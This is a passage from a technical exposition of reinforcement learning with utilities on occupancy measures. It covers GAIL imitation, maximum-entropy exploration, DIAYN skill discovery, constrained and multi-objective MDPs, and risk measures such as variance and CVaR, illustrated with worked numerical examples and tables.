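Exact matching has a practical problem, which is that the designer has only a finite number of demonstrations. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in them, and an agent that matches the recorded frequencies exactly must avoid all of those pairs, even the harmless ones. Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), minimises a smoother measure of difference called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

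JS(d, d_E) = KL(d ‖ m) + KL(d_E ‖ m), where m = (d + d_E)/2

This divergence is zero when the two occupancies are equal and, with this definition, is at most 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386. It is convex in d, so its negative is a concave utility. The full objective can include a bonus for action entropy, though Ho and Ermon set the bonus to zero in all but one of their tasks.

GAIL does not need to calculate either occupancy measure. It trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D(s,a) that a state-action pair came from the agent rather than the expert. The best possible discriminator has D = d / (d + d_E). The agent learns to minimize log D over the steps it takes, and log D is lower for pairs that look more like the expert's. In each round of training, the agent acts in the environment, GAIL updates the discriminator on the new data, and the policy takes a small step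 to reduce the expected value of this objective.

The commuter example shows how this differs from a fixed reward. The expert takes the first route with probability 0.7. The table gives the best discriminator's values for three agents.

| Agent's share on first route | D(first) | D(second) | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.563 | 0.250 | Second |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.625 | First |

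The cost pushes the agent towards 0.7 from either side because the discriminator changes with the agent. If the discriminator stayed fixed as in the first row, the agent would learn to take the second route every day. In the middle row, both routes have the same cost, so a new agent could not learn from the costs what the expert does.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure walk. They trained an expert on each task's cost function, then gave the imitation methods small sets of its trajectories, each containing about 50 state-action pairs. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action in each state, and with two methods that match a fixed list of features.

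On the larger tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. On the humanoid it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. The feature-matching methods did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". Behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with an arm. GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as training the expert from the true cost.

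These scores measure how well the imitators performed the tasks, and an imitator can perform as well as the expert without dividing its time among states and actions in the same way. The experiments are therefore good evidence that occupancy matching produces competent imitators from a few demonstrations, but weaker evidence that it reproduces an expert's mixture of behaviour.

### Which divergence to use

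The choice of divergence matters only when the agent cannot match the expert exactly, because it then determines which errors are worse. For example, an expert approaching a tree might go left or right with probability 0.495 each and hit the tree with probability 0.01. One imitator always goes left. Another chooses among left, right and straight ahead with equal probability, so it hits the tree a third of the time.

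| Measure of difference | Always left | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| KL(d ‖ d_E) | 0.703 | 0.905 |
| KL(d_E ‖ d) | Infinite | 0.356 |
| JS(d, d_E) | 0.437 | 0.225 |

Only the first measure, KL(d ‖ d_E), favours the imitator that avoids the tree, because it heavily penalises the agent for doing things the expert rarely does. KL(d_E ‖ d) penalises the agent for leaving out things the expert often does, so it favours the second imitator, as does GAIL's divergence in this example. A designer who would accept either way round the tree should therefore use KL(d ‖ d_E), and one who needs both ways represented has a reason to use one of the others.

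In *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) define a utility equal to the expected reward minus c × KL(d ‖ d_E), where the constant c sets the weight on resembling the expert. This utility requires an estimate of the agent's occupancy. Earlier methods counted visits to each state-action pair, which is not feasible in large environments, so Barakat and colleagues fit a parametric distribution, such as a neural network, to the states the agent visits. They report promising results on learning from demonstrations in both discrete and continuous environments.

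GAIL remains a standard reference point. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), on multi-agent imitation, restates GAIL as occupancy matching with an entropy bonus. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) accepts that GAIL succeeds at imitation on many tasks, but warns against using it to learn what the expert values. The Bellman equation relates the value of an action to the value of the state that follows, and correct value estimates must satisfy it at every state-action pair. Matching occupancies can at most match an average of the errors in that equation. An agent may therefore match the expert's occupancy while its value estimates remain wrong, which matters for predicting how the expert would act after the environment changes.

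### Exploring three rooms

In pure exploration there is no expert and no reward. The agent's task is to visit as much of the environment as possible, usually to collect data or to prepare for later tasks. The standard utility is the entropy of the state occupancy, which ignores the actions:

U(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) = Σ_a d(s,a)

The entropy of the state distribution d(s) is concave in the state-action occupancy, because d(s) is linear in that occupancy. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of states, if the environment allows the agent to spend equal time in all of them.

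For example, an agent might start in a hall with two side rooms, B and C, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In the hall, nine of its ten actions lead to B and one leads to C. In each side room, five of its ten actions lead back to the hall and five leave it where it is.

| Policy | Hall | B | C | State entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter B and stay there | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Go back and forth between the hall and B | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.692 |
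| Choose all ten actions with equal probability | 0.379 | 0.559 | 0.062 | 0.866 |
| Choose B or C equally, then return with probability 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.099 |

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the hall, so it never visits one of the side rooms. Its entropy therefore cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.693. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so no reward makes the last policy the only optimal one.

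Entropy acts like a reward that falls as the agent spends more time in a state. Up to a constant, the benefit of slightly more time in a state is −log d(s). For the policy that chooses all actions with equal probability, these values are 0.97 in the hall, 0.58 in B and 2.78 in C. If the designer trained a new agent on these values as fixed rewards, it would enter C and stay there. C would then be the most visited room, with a value of only 0.11, and the agent would never visit B. The reward therefore has to keep changing, and *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) handles this with an algorithm that returns a mixture of all the policies it has trained.

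The third row shows why entropy over states differs from entropy over actions. An agent that picks all ten actions equally often has the highest possible action entropy in every room, yet it spends only 6% of its time in C, because nine of the hall's ten actions have the same effect. The policy in the last row chooses actions less randomly but explores much better. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for action entropy, therefore encourages varied actions but doesn't ensure that they lead the agent to new states.

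*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) studies the long-run average version of state entropy. Most methods must repeatedly run the current policy to estimate how often it visits each state. Kulkarni's algorithm, EVE, avoids these runs by calculating the policy from eigenvectors, and it explored about as well as methods that need the runs. The experiments used deterministic grid worlds, so they do not show how well EVE works in large or unpredictable environments.

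### Matching a target distribution

Equal coverage is not always desirable. In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) let the designer choose a target distribution p* over states, and the agent minimises KL(d ‖ p*). A roboticist might give dangerous states low probability. If the target is uniform, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising state entropy.

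The divergence splits into two parts:

−KL(d ‖ p*) = Σ d(s) log p*(s) + H(d)

The first part is the expected value of an ordinary reward, log p*(s). Lee and colleagues point out that an agent maximising only this part goes to the target's most probable states instead of matching the target distribution. Suppose the target in the three-room example is 0.2 for the hall, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C.

| Policy | Time in hall, B and C | Expected reward log p* | KL from target |
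|---|---|---|---|
| Enter C and stay | 0.1, 0, 0.9 | −0.621 | 0.296 |
| Match the target | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −0.950 | 0 |
| Equal time everywhere | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −1.243 | 0.145 |

"Enter C and stay" earns the highest reward, although it is the furthest of the three from the target. The entropy term corrects this by making time in C less valuable the more time the agent spends there.

Lee and colleagues use the same reasoning to criticise earlier curiosity bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching states it has rarely seen or cannot yet predict. These bonuses fade to zero as the agent learns, so they can help it find a reward during training but do not leave it with a policy that explores. State entropy still favours a varied policy at the end of training. Lee and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy is optimal for a class of tasks in which the agent must reach an unknown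 goal. In their experiments, on simulated and real tasks, agents that directly optimised the matching objective explored and adapted to new tasks faster than agents using earlier methods.

### Skills that differ from one another

An exploring agent learns one policy that goes everywhere. Skill discovery instead produces several policies that each go somewhere different, in the hope that some will be useful when a task arrives. The best-known method is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*. The agent receives a skill number z at the start of each run, drawn from a fixed distribution p(z), and follows the corresponding policy throughout. The main part of the objective is the mutual information between the skill and the states, which measures how much an observer learns about z by seeing one state s:

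I(S;Z) = average of [log p(z|s) − log p(z)]

The average is over skills drawn from p(z) and states drawn from d_z. Zahavy and colleagues rewrite this as a function of occupancy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the skill given the state is

p(z|s) = p(z) d_z(s) / d̄(s), where d̄(s) = Σ_k p(k) d_k(s)

Dividing by p(z) and taking logarithms turns the bracket into log[d_z(s) / d̄(s)]. Averaged over the states that skill z visits, this is KL(d_z ‖ d̄), and so

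I(S;Z) = Σ_z p(z) KL(d_z ‖ d̄)

Mutual information is the average divergence of the skills' occupancies from their mean, so it scores a set of policies rather than each policy separately. Suppose the agent in the three-room example has two equally likely skills. If one enters B and stays while the other enters C and stays, the mean occupancy is (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), and each skill's divergence from it is 0.9 × log 2 = 0.624, which is also the score. If both skills enter B and stay, the score is 0. Two copies of the policy that divides its time equally among the rooms also score 0, although that policy is the best one for exploration. The maximum score for two skills is log 2 = 0.693, but no pair can reach it here because both skills start in the hall, where an observer cannot tell them apart.

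Fixed rewards fall short here for a different reason than in exploration. Each finished skill is easy to express, since a reward for being in B would produce the first and a reward for being in C would produce the second. But the designer would have to decide in advance where each skill goes, which skill discovery is meant to avoid. A single reward for all the skills, based only on the state, would not reward them for differing from each other.

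DIAYN's mutual-information objective is related to exploration because the entropy of the mean occupancy equals the mutual information plus the average entropy of the individual skills. For the skills that stay in B and C in the three-room example, this gives 0.949 = 0.624 + 0.325. Lee and colleagues therefore describe mutual-information methods as almost performing distribution matching, but without the term that makes each skill explore widely. They suggest this omission may be why earlier methods of this kind had failed to scale to complex tasks.

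### The same expression in GAIL and DIAYN

Zahavy and colleagues show that GAIL uses the same expression as DIAYN. Let there be two equally likely "skills", where the first is the agent and the second is the expert, whose policy is fixed. The average divergence from the mean is then

½ KL(d ‖ m) + ½ KL(d_E ‖ m)

which is half of Ho and Ermon's Jensen–Shannon divergence. GAIL minimises this expression and DIAYN maximises it. In both methods a discriminator guesses which policy produced a state (or, in GAIL, a state-action pair). A GAIL agent does well when the discriminator cannot tell it from the expert, and a DIAYN skill does well when the discriminator recognises it.

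The opposite signs put the two methods in different classes of problem. KL divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, so the average divergence is a convex function of all the occupancies. Minimising it is a convex MDP, but maximising it is not. In the three-room example, skill 1 can take B and skill 2 can take C, or the other way round, and either assignment scores 0.624. Averaging the two assignments gives both skills the same occupancy, (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), and a score of 0. A concave utility would give the average at least 0.624, so the guarantees for concave utilities do not apply to DIAYN.

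### What DIAYN learned

DIAYN cannot calculate p(z|s) exactly, so it trains a discriminator, q(z|s), to estimate it. Each skill receives a reward of log q(z|s) − log p(z). With two equally likely skills, the reward is 0 in a state where the discriminator cannot distinguish them, and it approaches 0.693 as the discriminator becomes certain of the active skill. The full objective also rewards random actions within each skill. This pushes the skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly near another one is hard to recognise. The discriminator's input is the state, not the action, so gripping a cup with a different force does not increase a robot arm's reward from the discriminator if the cup does not move.

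Eysenbach and colleagues keep the skill distribution p(z) uniform. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, learned p(z) and soon sampled only a handful of skills, because skills that were already distinctive were sampled more often and so received most of the training.

In the 2018 experiments, simulated robots learned skills without any task reward. A two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. An ant-like robot learned to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line. In two classic control tasks, balancing a pendulum and driving a car up a hill, some of the skills solved the task although the agent had never received the task's reward.

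The skills also helped with later learning. An agent that started from the best skill learned the standard running and hopping tasks faster than one that started from scratch, although this comparison did not count the time spent learning the skills. In another test, a second policy learned to choose which skill to use for the next 10 or 100 steps, and this outperformed several standard algorithms at getting the cheetah over hurdles and guiding the ant through five waypoints. The ant did better still when the discriminator received only the ant's centre of mass, which restricted the skills to different ways of moving around. That improvement depended on the designer knowing which differences mattered, since mutual information alone rewards falling over as much as running if the two are equally easy to recognise.

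*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) identifies a limit on what such methods can learn. It studies an idealised version that can assign any probability to any policy, and proves that the resulting skills lie at corners of the polytope of state occupancies, so every skill is optimal for some reward. But apart from special cases, there are at most as many distinct skills as there are states. An environment with ten states and four actions could have up to 4^10, or about a million, corners, and the method would find no more than ten of them. Any further skills would be duplicates. An agent that receives a new reward and picks the best of its skills will therefore often do worse than the optimum.

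The mean occupancy of the skills has a stronger guarantee. Maximising mutual information also minimises the divergence between the mean and the policy whose occupancy is furthest from it. Eysenbach and colleagues use this to prove that the mean is the best starting point when an adversary chooses the reward and the agent is penalised by the KL divergence from that starting point. The proof assumes that the agent can adjust its state occupancy directly, whereas real algorithms adjust a policy's parameters and must learn from experience how each change affects the states the agent visits.

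## Constraints, several objectives and risk aversion

Designers often have a reward that describes most of what they want, but also need to limit a side effect, balance that reward against others or make the agent cautious. A utility on occupancy can express limits on averages and trade-offs between them. It can express only some kinds of caution, because an occupancy measure averages over runs and some risks depend on how the runs differ.

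### A budget for cost

A constrained MDP has a cost c(s,a) as well as a reward, and a limit b on the cost. The problem is to

maximise Σ r(s,a) d(s,a), subject to Σ c(s,a) d(s,a) ≤ b

over all achievable occupancy measures. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual textbook form, which limits the expected discounted sum of costs. With γ = 0.9, a limit of 0.3 on the average becomes a limit of 3 on that sum.

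The constraint is linear in d, so the problem is still a linear programme. It can also be written as maximising a utility U(d) that equals the expected reward if d satisfies the limit and −∞ if it does not. This utility is concave because the expected reward is linear in d and the average of two occupancies that satisfy the limit also satisfies it.

Suppose there is one state with two actions. *Work* has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, *rest* has neither, and the expected cost can be at most 0.3. If the agent works with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the best policy works 30% of the time. Always working exceeds the cost limit, and always resting earns no reward.

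The limit cuts through the occupancy polytope and creates a new corner at p = 0.3, which no deterministic policy can reach. A corner of a linear programme has at most one non-zero entry per constraint, and this programme has one constraint per state plus one per cost limit. With a single limit, some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

The standard way to solve such problems is to charge the agent a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of cost. The price is known as a Lagrange multiplier, and the resulting objective is the Lagrangian:

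L(d, λ) = Σ r d − λ (Σ c d − b)

For a fixed λ, this is the expected value of an ordinary reward, r − λc, plus a constant. In the example it equals (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ.

| Price λ | Reward for work, minus the price | Best p | Highest value of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | Any | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |

The maximum of L over p is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.3, the reward of the best policy within the limit. This equality is called strong duality. It lets us calculate the highest reward the agent can earn within the limit from the correct λ, but not the policy that earns it. At λ = 1, working and resting are equally good, so p = 0.3 ties with every other value of p, including those that break the limit. The agent always works if λ is lower and always rests if λ is higher.

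*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the available actions with equal probability achieves this. The Lagrangian gives a reward of 1 at the base, λ₁ in the first region and λ₂ in the second. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the regions. If either is above 1, the agent stays in the region with the higher multiplier. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same reward.

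Their remedy is to keep adjusting the weight on each region while the agent acts, and to include these weights in the state. A region's weight rises when the agent has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent more than enough, so the weight records the shortfall. The agent keeps switching between policies, and although none of them meets the requirements alone, its long-run shares of time do. In a larger test with four regions, which required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs satisfied every requirement.

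Constraints can also be easier to specify than weights. The correct weight depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer usually does not know, while "at most 30% of the time" means the same thing in every environment. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets the reward to zero and describes robot tasks entirely through constraints, so that the multipliers replace hand-tuned weights.

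A constrained MDP does not rank the policies that break the limit, since they all score −∞. Skalse and Abate define a version that ranks them by how close they come to the threshold, which helps an agent that has not yet found an acceptable policy.

### Convex sets of acceptable behaviour

Some requirements restrict the occupancy to a convex set with a curved boundary, rather than limiting a single total. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) gives several examples. The agent might have to stay within some distance of an expert's occupancy, or keep its entropy above a minimum. Imitation and exploration are then conditions on how the agent earns an ordinary reward, instead of goals. Another example protects against a mistake in the assumed cost function c. The designer specifies a convex set of plausible costs c′ and requires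 Σ (c′ − c) d ≤ ε for all of them, so that the total cost under any plausible c′ is at most ε above the total under c.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) developed a method for training an agent to bring the expected discounted totals of a list of measurements into any convex set the designer chooses. The designer also chooses the measurements, such as whether the agent hits a rock or which cell of a grid it is in. A reward can be one of the measurements, with a minimum set for its expected discounted total.

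Their algorithm, ApproPO, turns this into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. In a simplified version for the work-and-rest example, with a target of exactly 30% work, the algorithm keeps a number λ and trains each new policy with a reward of −λ for working. If λ is negative, the policy always works, which is 0.7 above the target, so the algorithm raises λ by 0.7 of a small step. If λ is positive, the policy always rests, which is 0.3 below the target, so the algorithm lowers λ by 0.3 of a step. These changes balance only if 30% of the policies work. With more measurements, λ is a vector, but the procedure is the same.

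As in Abbeel and Ng's method, the result is a mixture of all the trained policies, and the agent picks one at random for each run. Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that after T rounds the mixture's distance from the target set exceeds the minimum by at most a term proportional to 1/√T, plus an error that depends on how well the agent solves each round's problem. Halving the first term takes four times as many rounds, and more rounds do not reduce that error.

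The test of ApproPO used a small "Mars rover" grid, where the agent has to reach the opposite corner without hitting rocks and 5% of its actions are replaced by random ones. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2, and the reward at least −0.17. After about 8,000 steps, ApproPO met both requirements and matched the reward of RCPO, an earlier method for simple cost limits. In a second version, the agent's distribution over cells also had to be within 0.12 of a uniform distribution over the upper-right half of the grid. ApproPO reached a more varied policy here, while RCPO cannot enforce such a constraint. The experiment shows that the extra constraint is workable, but the grid is tiny, and ApproPO must solve many reinforcement learning problems to produce one mixture of policies.

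A mixture also satisfies constraints only on average. In the work-and-rest example, the agent works throughout 30% of its runs and rests throughout the others, so its cost averages 0.3 but is either 1 or 0 in any single run. Similarly, a rover could meet its limit on rocks by mixing safe policies with a few reckless ones. Someone who needs every run to be safe has to constrain something other than expected occupancy.

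A set of constraints may also be impossible to satisfy. The algorithm of Grontas and colleagues detects this and finds a policy that violates the constraints as little as possible, but it requires known transition probabilities.

### Balancing several returns

When there are k rewards, each policy has k expected returns, v_i = Σ r_i(s,a) d(s,a). A designer can combine them with any function g:

U(d) = g(v₁, …, v_k)

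If g is concave, so is U, because each v_i is linear in d. Weighted sums are concave, and so is the minimum, which scores a policy by the objective on which it does worst.

For example, a clinic van visits one of two villages each day. Its staff can treat 4 patients in the nearer village or 1 in the farther one. If the van goes to the nearer village with probability p, the average number of treatments a day is 4p in the nearer village and 1 − p in the farther one.

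| Rule for combining the returns | Best p | Nearer village | Distant village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum of logarithms | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Only the sum can be written as an ordinary reward. Maximizing it treats the most patients, but none from the distant village. If the sum is weighted, the van goes only to the distant village when a patient there counts for more than 4 times as much as one in the nearer village, and only to the nearer village when the ratio is less than 4. At exactly 4, all values of p tie, as they did at the correct multiplier in the constrained problem. The minimum and the sum of logarithms have different optimal policies, but both policies correspond to this same ratio, so the weights cannot select the one the designer prefers.

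A non-concave rule can sometimes be replaced by a concave one that ranks policies in the same order. The product v₁v₂ is not concave, because it grows quadratically when both returns rise together, but log v₁ + log v₂ is concave and gives the same ranking. No such replacement exists for a rule that counts how many returns reach a target. If the targets are 3 treatments a day in the nearer village and 0.9 in the distant one, always visiting the same village meets one target, while dividing the days equally meets neither. Every increasing transformation of the count still ranks the equal division below both single-village policies, so none can be concave.

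Skalse and Abate show that only weighted sums reduce to a single reward, and they compare this result to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he studied groups in which the members and the group as a whole rank lotteries by expected utility. He showed that if such a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Someone who ranks lotteries by the minimum of the members' expected utilities therefore has to give up one of these conditions. In the van example, the group no longer ranks lotteries by expected utility, because the minimum is higher for a fair lottery between the villages than for a guaranteed visit to either.

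Whether that preference is reasonable depends partly on what happens over time. A van that picks a village at random each morning serves both villages over time. A van that picks once, with the same probabilities, and then returns to that village forever gives each village the same expected number of treatments. The minimum of the expected returns is therefore equal for the two vans, although the second always leaves one village with no care.

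### Risk within a run and between runs

Risk aversion can mean avoiding fluctuations during a run or avoiding uncertainty about the total. Occupancy measures are well suited to the first. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, define the volatility of a policy as the variance of its reward at a single step, with the steps weighted by discounted time:

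ν² = Σ d(s,a) (r(s,a) − J)², where J = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a)

This depends on the policy only through d. The variance of the total return can depend on more than d when policies may have memory. Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. One agent tosses a fair coin at every step to choose its action. Another tosses it once and repeats the chosen action forever. On average, both spend half their discounted time on each action, so they have the same occupancy measure.

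To keep returns between 0 and 1, multiply them by 1 − γ. The agent that tosses once has a return of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the variance is 0.25. For the agent that tosses at every step, the rewards are independent and their variances add up:

(1 − γ)² × 0.25 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.25 × (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) = 0.013

A third agent tosses the coin once to choose its first action and then alternates. It has the same occupancy measure, but its return is always 0.526 or 0.474.

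| Agent | Variance of reward per step | Variance of return | Average return in the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses once and repeats | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tosses at every step | 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.30 |
| Tosses once, then alternates | 0.25 | 0.0007 | 0.47 |

The difference comes from correlations between steps. For the first agent, a good first step guarantees good later steps. For the second, later steps are independent of the first, and for the third, a good first step makes the next one bad. Occupancy measures record how often each reward occurs but not which rewards occur together. Among stationary policies, d does in principle determine the variance, because it determines the probability of every run, but there is still no simple formula for the variance in terms of d.

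Bisi and colleagues prove that the variance of the return, on the 0-to-1 scale used here, is never greater than the variance per step. The two are equal for the agent that tosses once. Reducing volatility therefore limits uncertainty about the return, but it can be far too cautious, because for the agent that tosses at every step the bound is 19 times the return's actual variance.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, show how per-step reward variance can misrepresent risk. In their maze, the goal gives a fixed reward, one risky square gives a random reward, and every other step gives −1. A slightly longer path avoids the risky square, so its return has no variance. But raising the goal's reward from 10 to 20 increases this path's per-step variance from 10 to about 36.4, which makes the safe path look riskier.

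Reducing the variance of per-step rewards can severely impair learning. One method replaces each reward r with r − κr² + 2κry, where κ is the weight on risk and y is the agent's current average reward. With κ = 0.1 and y = −1, the goal's reward of 20 becomes −24, while an ordinary step's reward of −1 becomes −0.9. Luo and colleagues found that this change stopped the agent from reaching the goal.

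Bisi and colleagues consider a different use, in which a trading firm may check its positions every day, so large daily swings are a problem even if the yearly total is certain. Their example has two fully predictable paths, the second with a slightly higher return but 100 times the volatility. An agent that penalises only the variance of the return always takes the second path. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes both views and adopts the variance per step. The variance per step is a sensible measure of smoothness, but a designer worried about rare bad runs should not substitute it for the variance of the return.

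Even when volatility is the right measure, penalising it does not give a concave utility. Expanding the square gives

J − κν² = Σ (r − κr²) d + κJ²

The first term is linear in d and the second is convex, so the utility is convex. With κ = 2 in the example with rewards 0 and 1, an agent that chooses the better action with probability p has utility 2p² − p. If it starts at p = 0.1 and makes small improvements, it will move to p = 0, where the utility is 0, and never reach p = 1, where the utility is 1. A convex function on a polytope has a maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Unlike an entropy goal, this kind of risk aversion does not require randomness. A Markov reward can therefore identify the best policy, although the designer would have to know that policy to write the reward.

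*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that when the objective includes the variance of the return, policies with memory or randomness can outperform those with neither, and that finding the highest expected reward under a limit on variance is NP-hard. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that a deterministic policy can reach the optimum if it keeps track of the reward collected so far. Returns far above the mean raise the variance, as returns far below it do, so an agent that has been lucky may throw away reward to bring its total back towards the mean.

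Variance also depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the expected return but quadruples the variance, which can change which policy is best. Luo and colleagues instead propose the Gini deviation, half the average absolute difference between the returns of two independent runs, which only doubles when the rewards double. In their experiments, it produced cautious policies with high returns in tasks where variance-based methods failed to learn. Risk-aware GUMDPs apply a risk measure, such as entropic risk, to a general utility of each run rather than only to its return.

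### The worst steps and the worst runs

For rewards, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level β is the average of the worst β share of outcomes (the worst tenth at β = 0.1), so unusually good outcomes don't affect it. Like variance, it can be computed over steps or over runs. In the coin example, the average reward over the worst tenth of steps is 0 for all three agents, but the average over the worst tenth of runs differs clearly between them.

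Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply CVaR to steps, in both objectives and constraints. They use the formula

CVaR = maximum over t of Σ d(s,a) [t − max(t − r(s,a), 0)/β]

For a fixed t, the expression in brackets is an ordinary reward that heavily penalises any step with a reward below t. With β = 0.1 and t = 1, a reward of 1 counts as 1, but a reward of 0 counts as −9. If 5% of steps have a reward of 0 and the rest have a reward of 1, the adjusted rewards average 0.5. This equals the CVaR, since the worst tenth of steps is half zeros and half ones.

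CVaR is therefore a maximum of linear functions of d, so it is convex, not concave, and the occupancies that meet a minimum CVaR need not form a convex set. The policy just described has a CVaR of 0.5, and so does one with a reward of 0.5 at every step. In an equal mixture of the two, the worst tenth of steps consists of the 2.5% of all steps with reward 0 and another 7.5% with reward 0.5, which average 0.375. Both policies meet a minimum of 0.5 but their mixture does not, so ApproPO's guarantee does not cover this constraint.

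Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues deal with this by searching over t. With t fixed, the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP, and strong duality holds if some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare. It is not yet known whether strong duality holds for the full problem without such conditions. Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, adding random noise to the actions. The table compares it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on four navigation tasks. Cost in the table is the number of steps on which the robot broke a safety rule.

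| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, risk-averse | Reward, PPO | Reward, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The method eliminated violations in all four tasks, but it lost almost 90% of the reward in the Button task. PPO had no constraints in this comparison, so the table does not show how much of the improvement is due to CVaR and how much any constraint on the average would have achieved. The figures are also averages over only ten episodes with the simplest robot. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (2020) also defines risk on the occupancy measure, and the amount of data its method needs grows at the same rate as for an ordinary reward.

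Controlling the worst runs requires more information than d contains. The usual solution is to add the reward collected so far to the state. In the coin example, the three agents then have different occupancy measures because they pass through different states. After enough steps the state almost determines the return, so CVaR and variance become functions of occupancy in the enlarged process. This makes the state space much larger, since t coin tosses can produce up to 2^t different discounted totals. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) round the extra variable to a limited number of values and prove bounds on the resulting error. They also redesign the problem so that the agent receives a reward at every step, whereas earlier methods that added the reward total to the state gave it very few non-zero rewards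 to learn from.

Other recent work constrains the probability of a bad run directly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the chance that the total cost exceeds a threshold, which is a constraint on value at risk. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean and variance of the total:

P(total ≥ mean + k) ≤ variance / (variance + k²)

Suppose the rewards in the coin example are costs instead, and the designer will accept at most a 15% chance of a total of 0.8 or more. For the agent that tosses at every step, the bound is 0.013/(0.013 + 0.09), or about 13%, so the agent meets the designer's limit. The true probability is below 1%, so the bound can be very conservative. The agent that tosses once exceeds the threshold in half of its runs, but no constraint on expected occupancy can exclude it without also excluding the agent that tosses at every step.

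## Whether to score the average over many runs or the single run

In the coin example, three agents had the same occupancy measure but very different runs. A designer who cares about such differences can apply the utility U to the visits in each run instead of to the average visits over all possible runs. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most applications call for this. A firm can test a trading strategy in thousands of simulated markets, but it cannot reset the real market and try again. Doctors treat a patient once, and a robot that learned in simulation may get only one attempt in the physical world.

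### Averaging first or scoring first

The empirical occupancy of a single trial is the share of discounted time that the agent spent in each state-action pair during that run:

d̂(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t 1[s_t = s, a_t = a]

This is the formula for the occupancy measure with an indicator, 1[…], in place of the probability. For K independent trials, d̂_K is the average of the K empirical occupancies. It varies from one set of trials to the next, and its expected value is the occupancy measure d. This gives two objectives:

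| Objective | Formula | Order of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-occupancy | U(d) = U(E[d̂_K]) | Average the visits, then score |
| Finite-trial | E[U(d̂_K)] | Score the visits, then average |

If U is linear, it makes no difference whether U is applied before or after averaging, because E[Σ r d̂_K] = Σ r E[d̂_K] = Σ r d. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a linear U, so this choice never arises there. The policy with the highest expected return over a million simulated runs also has the highest expected return in one deployment.

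For a concave U, Jensen's inequality extends the definition of concavity from two occupancies to any number of them, so

E[U(d̂_K)] ≤ U(d)

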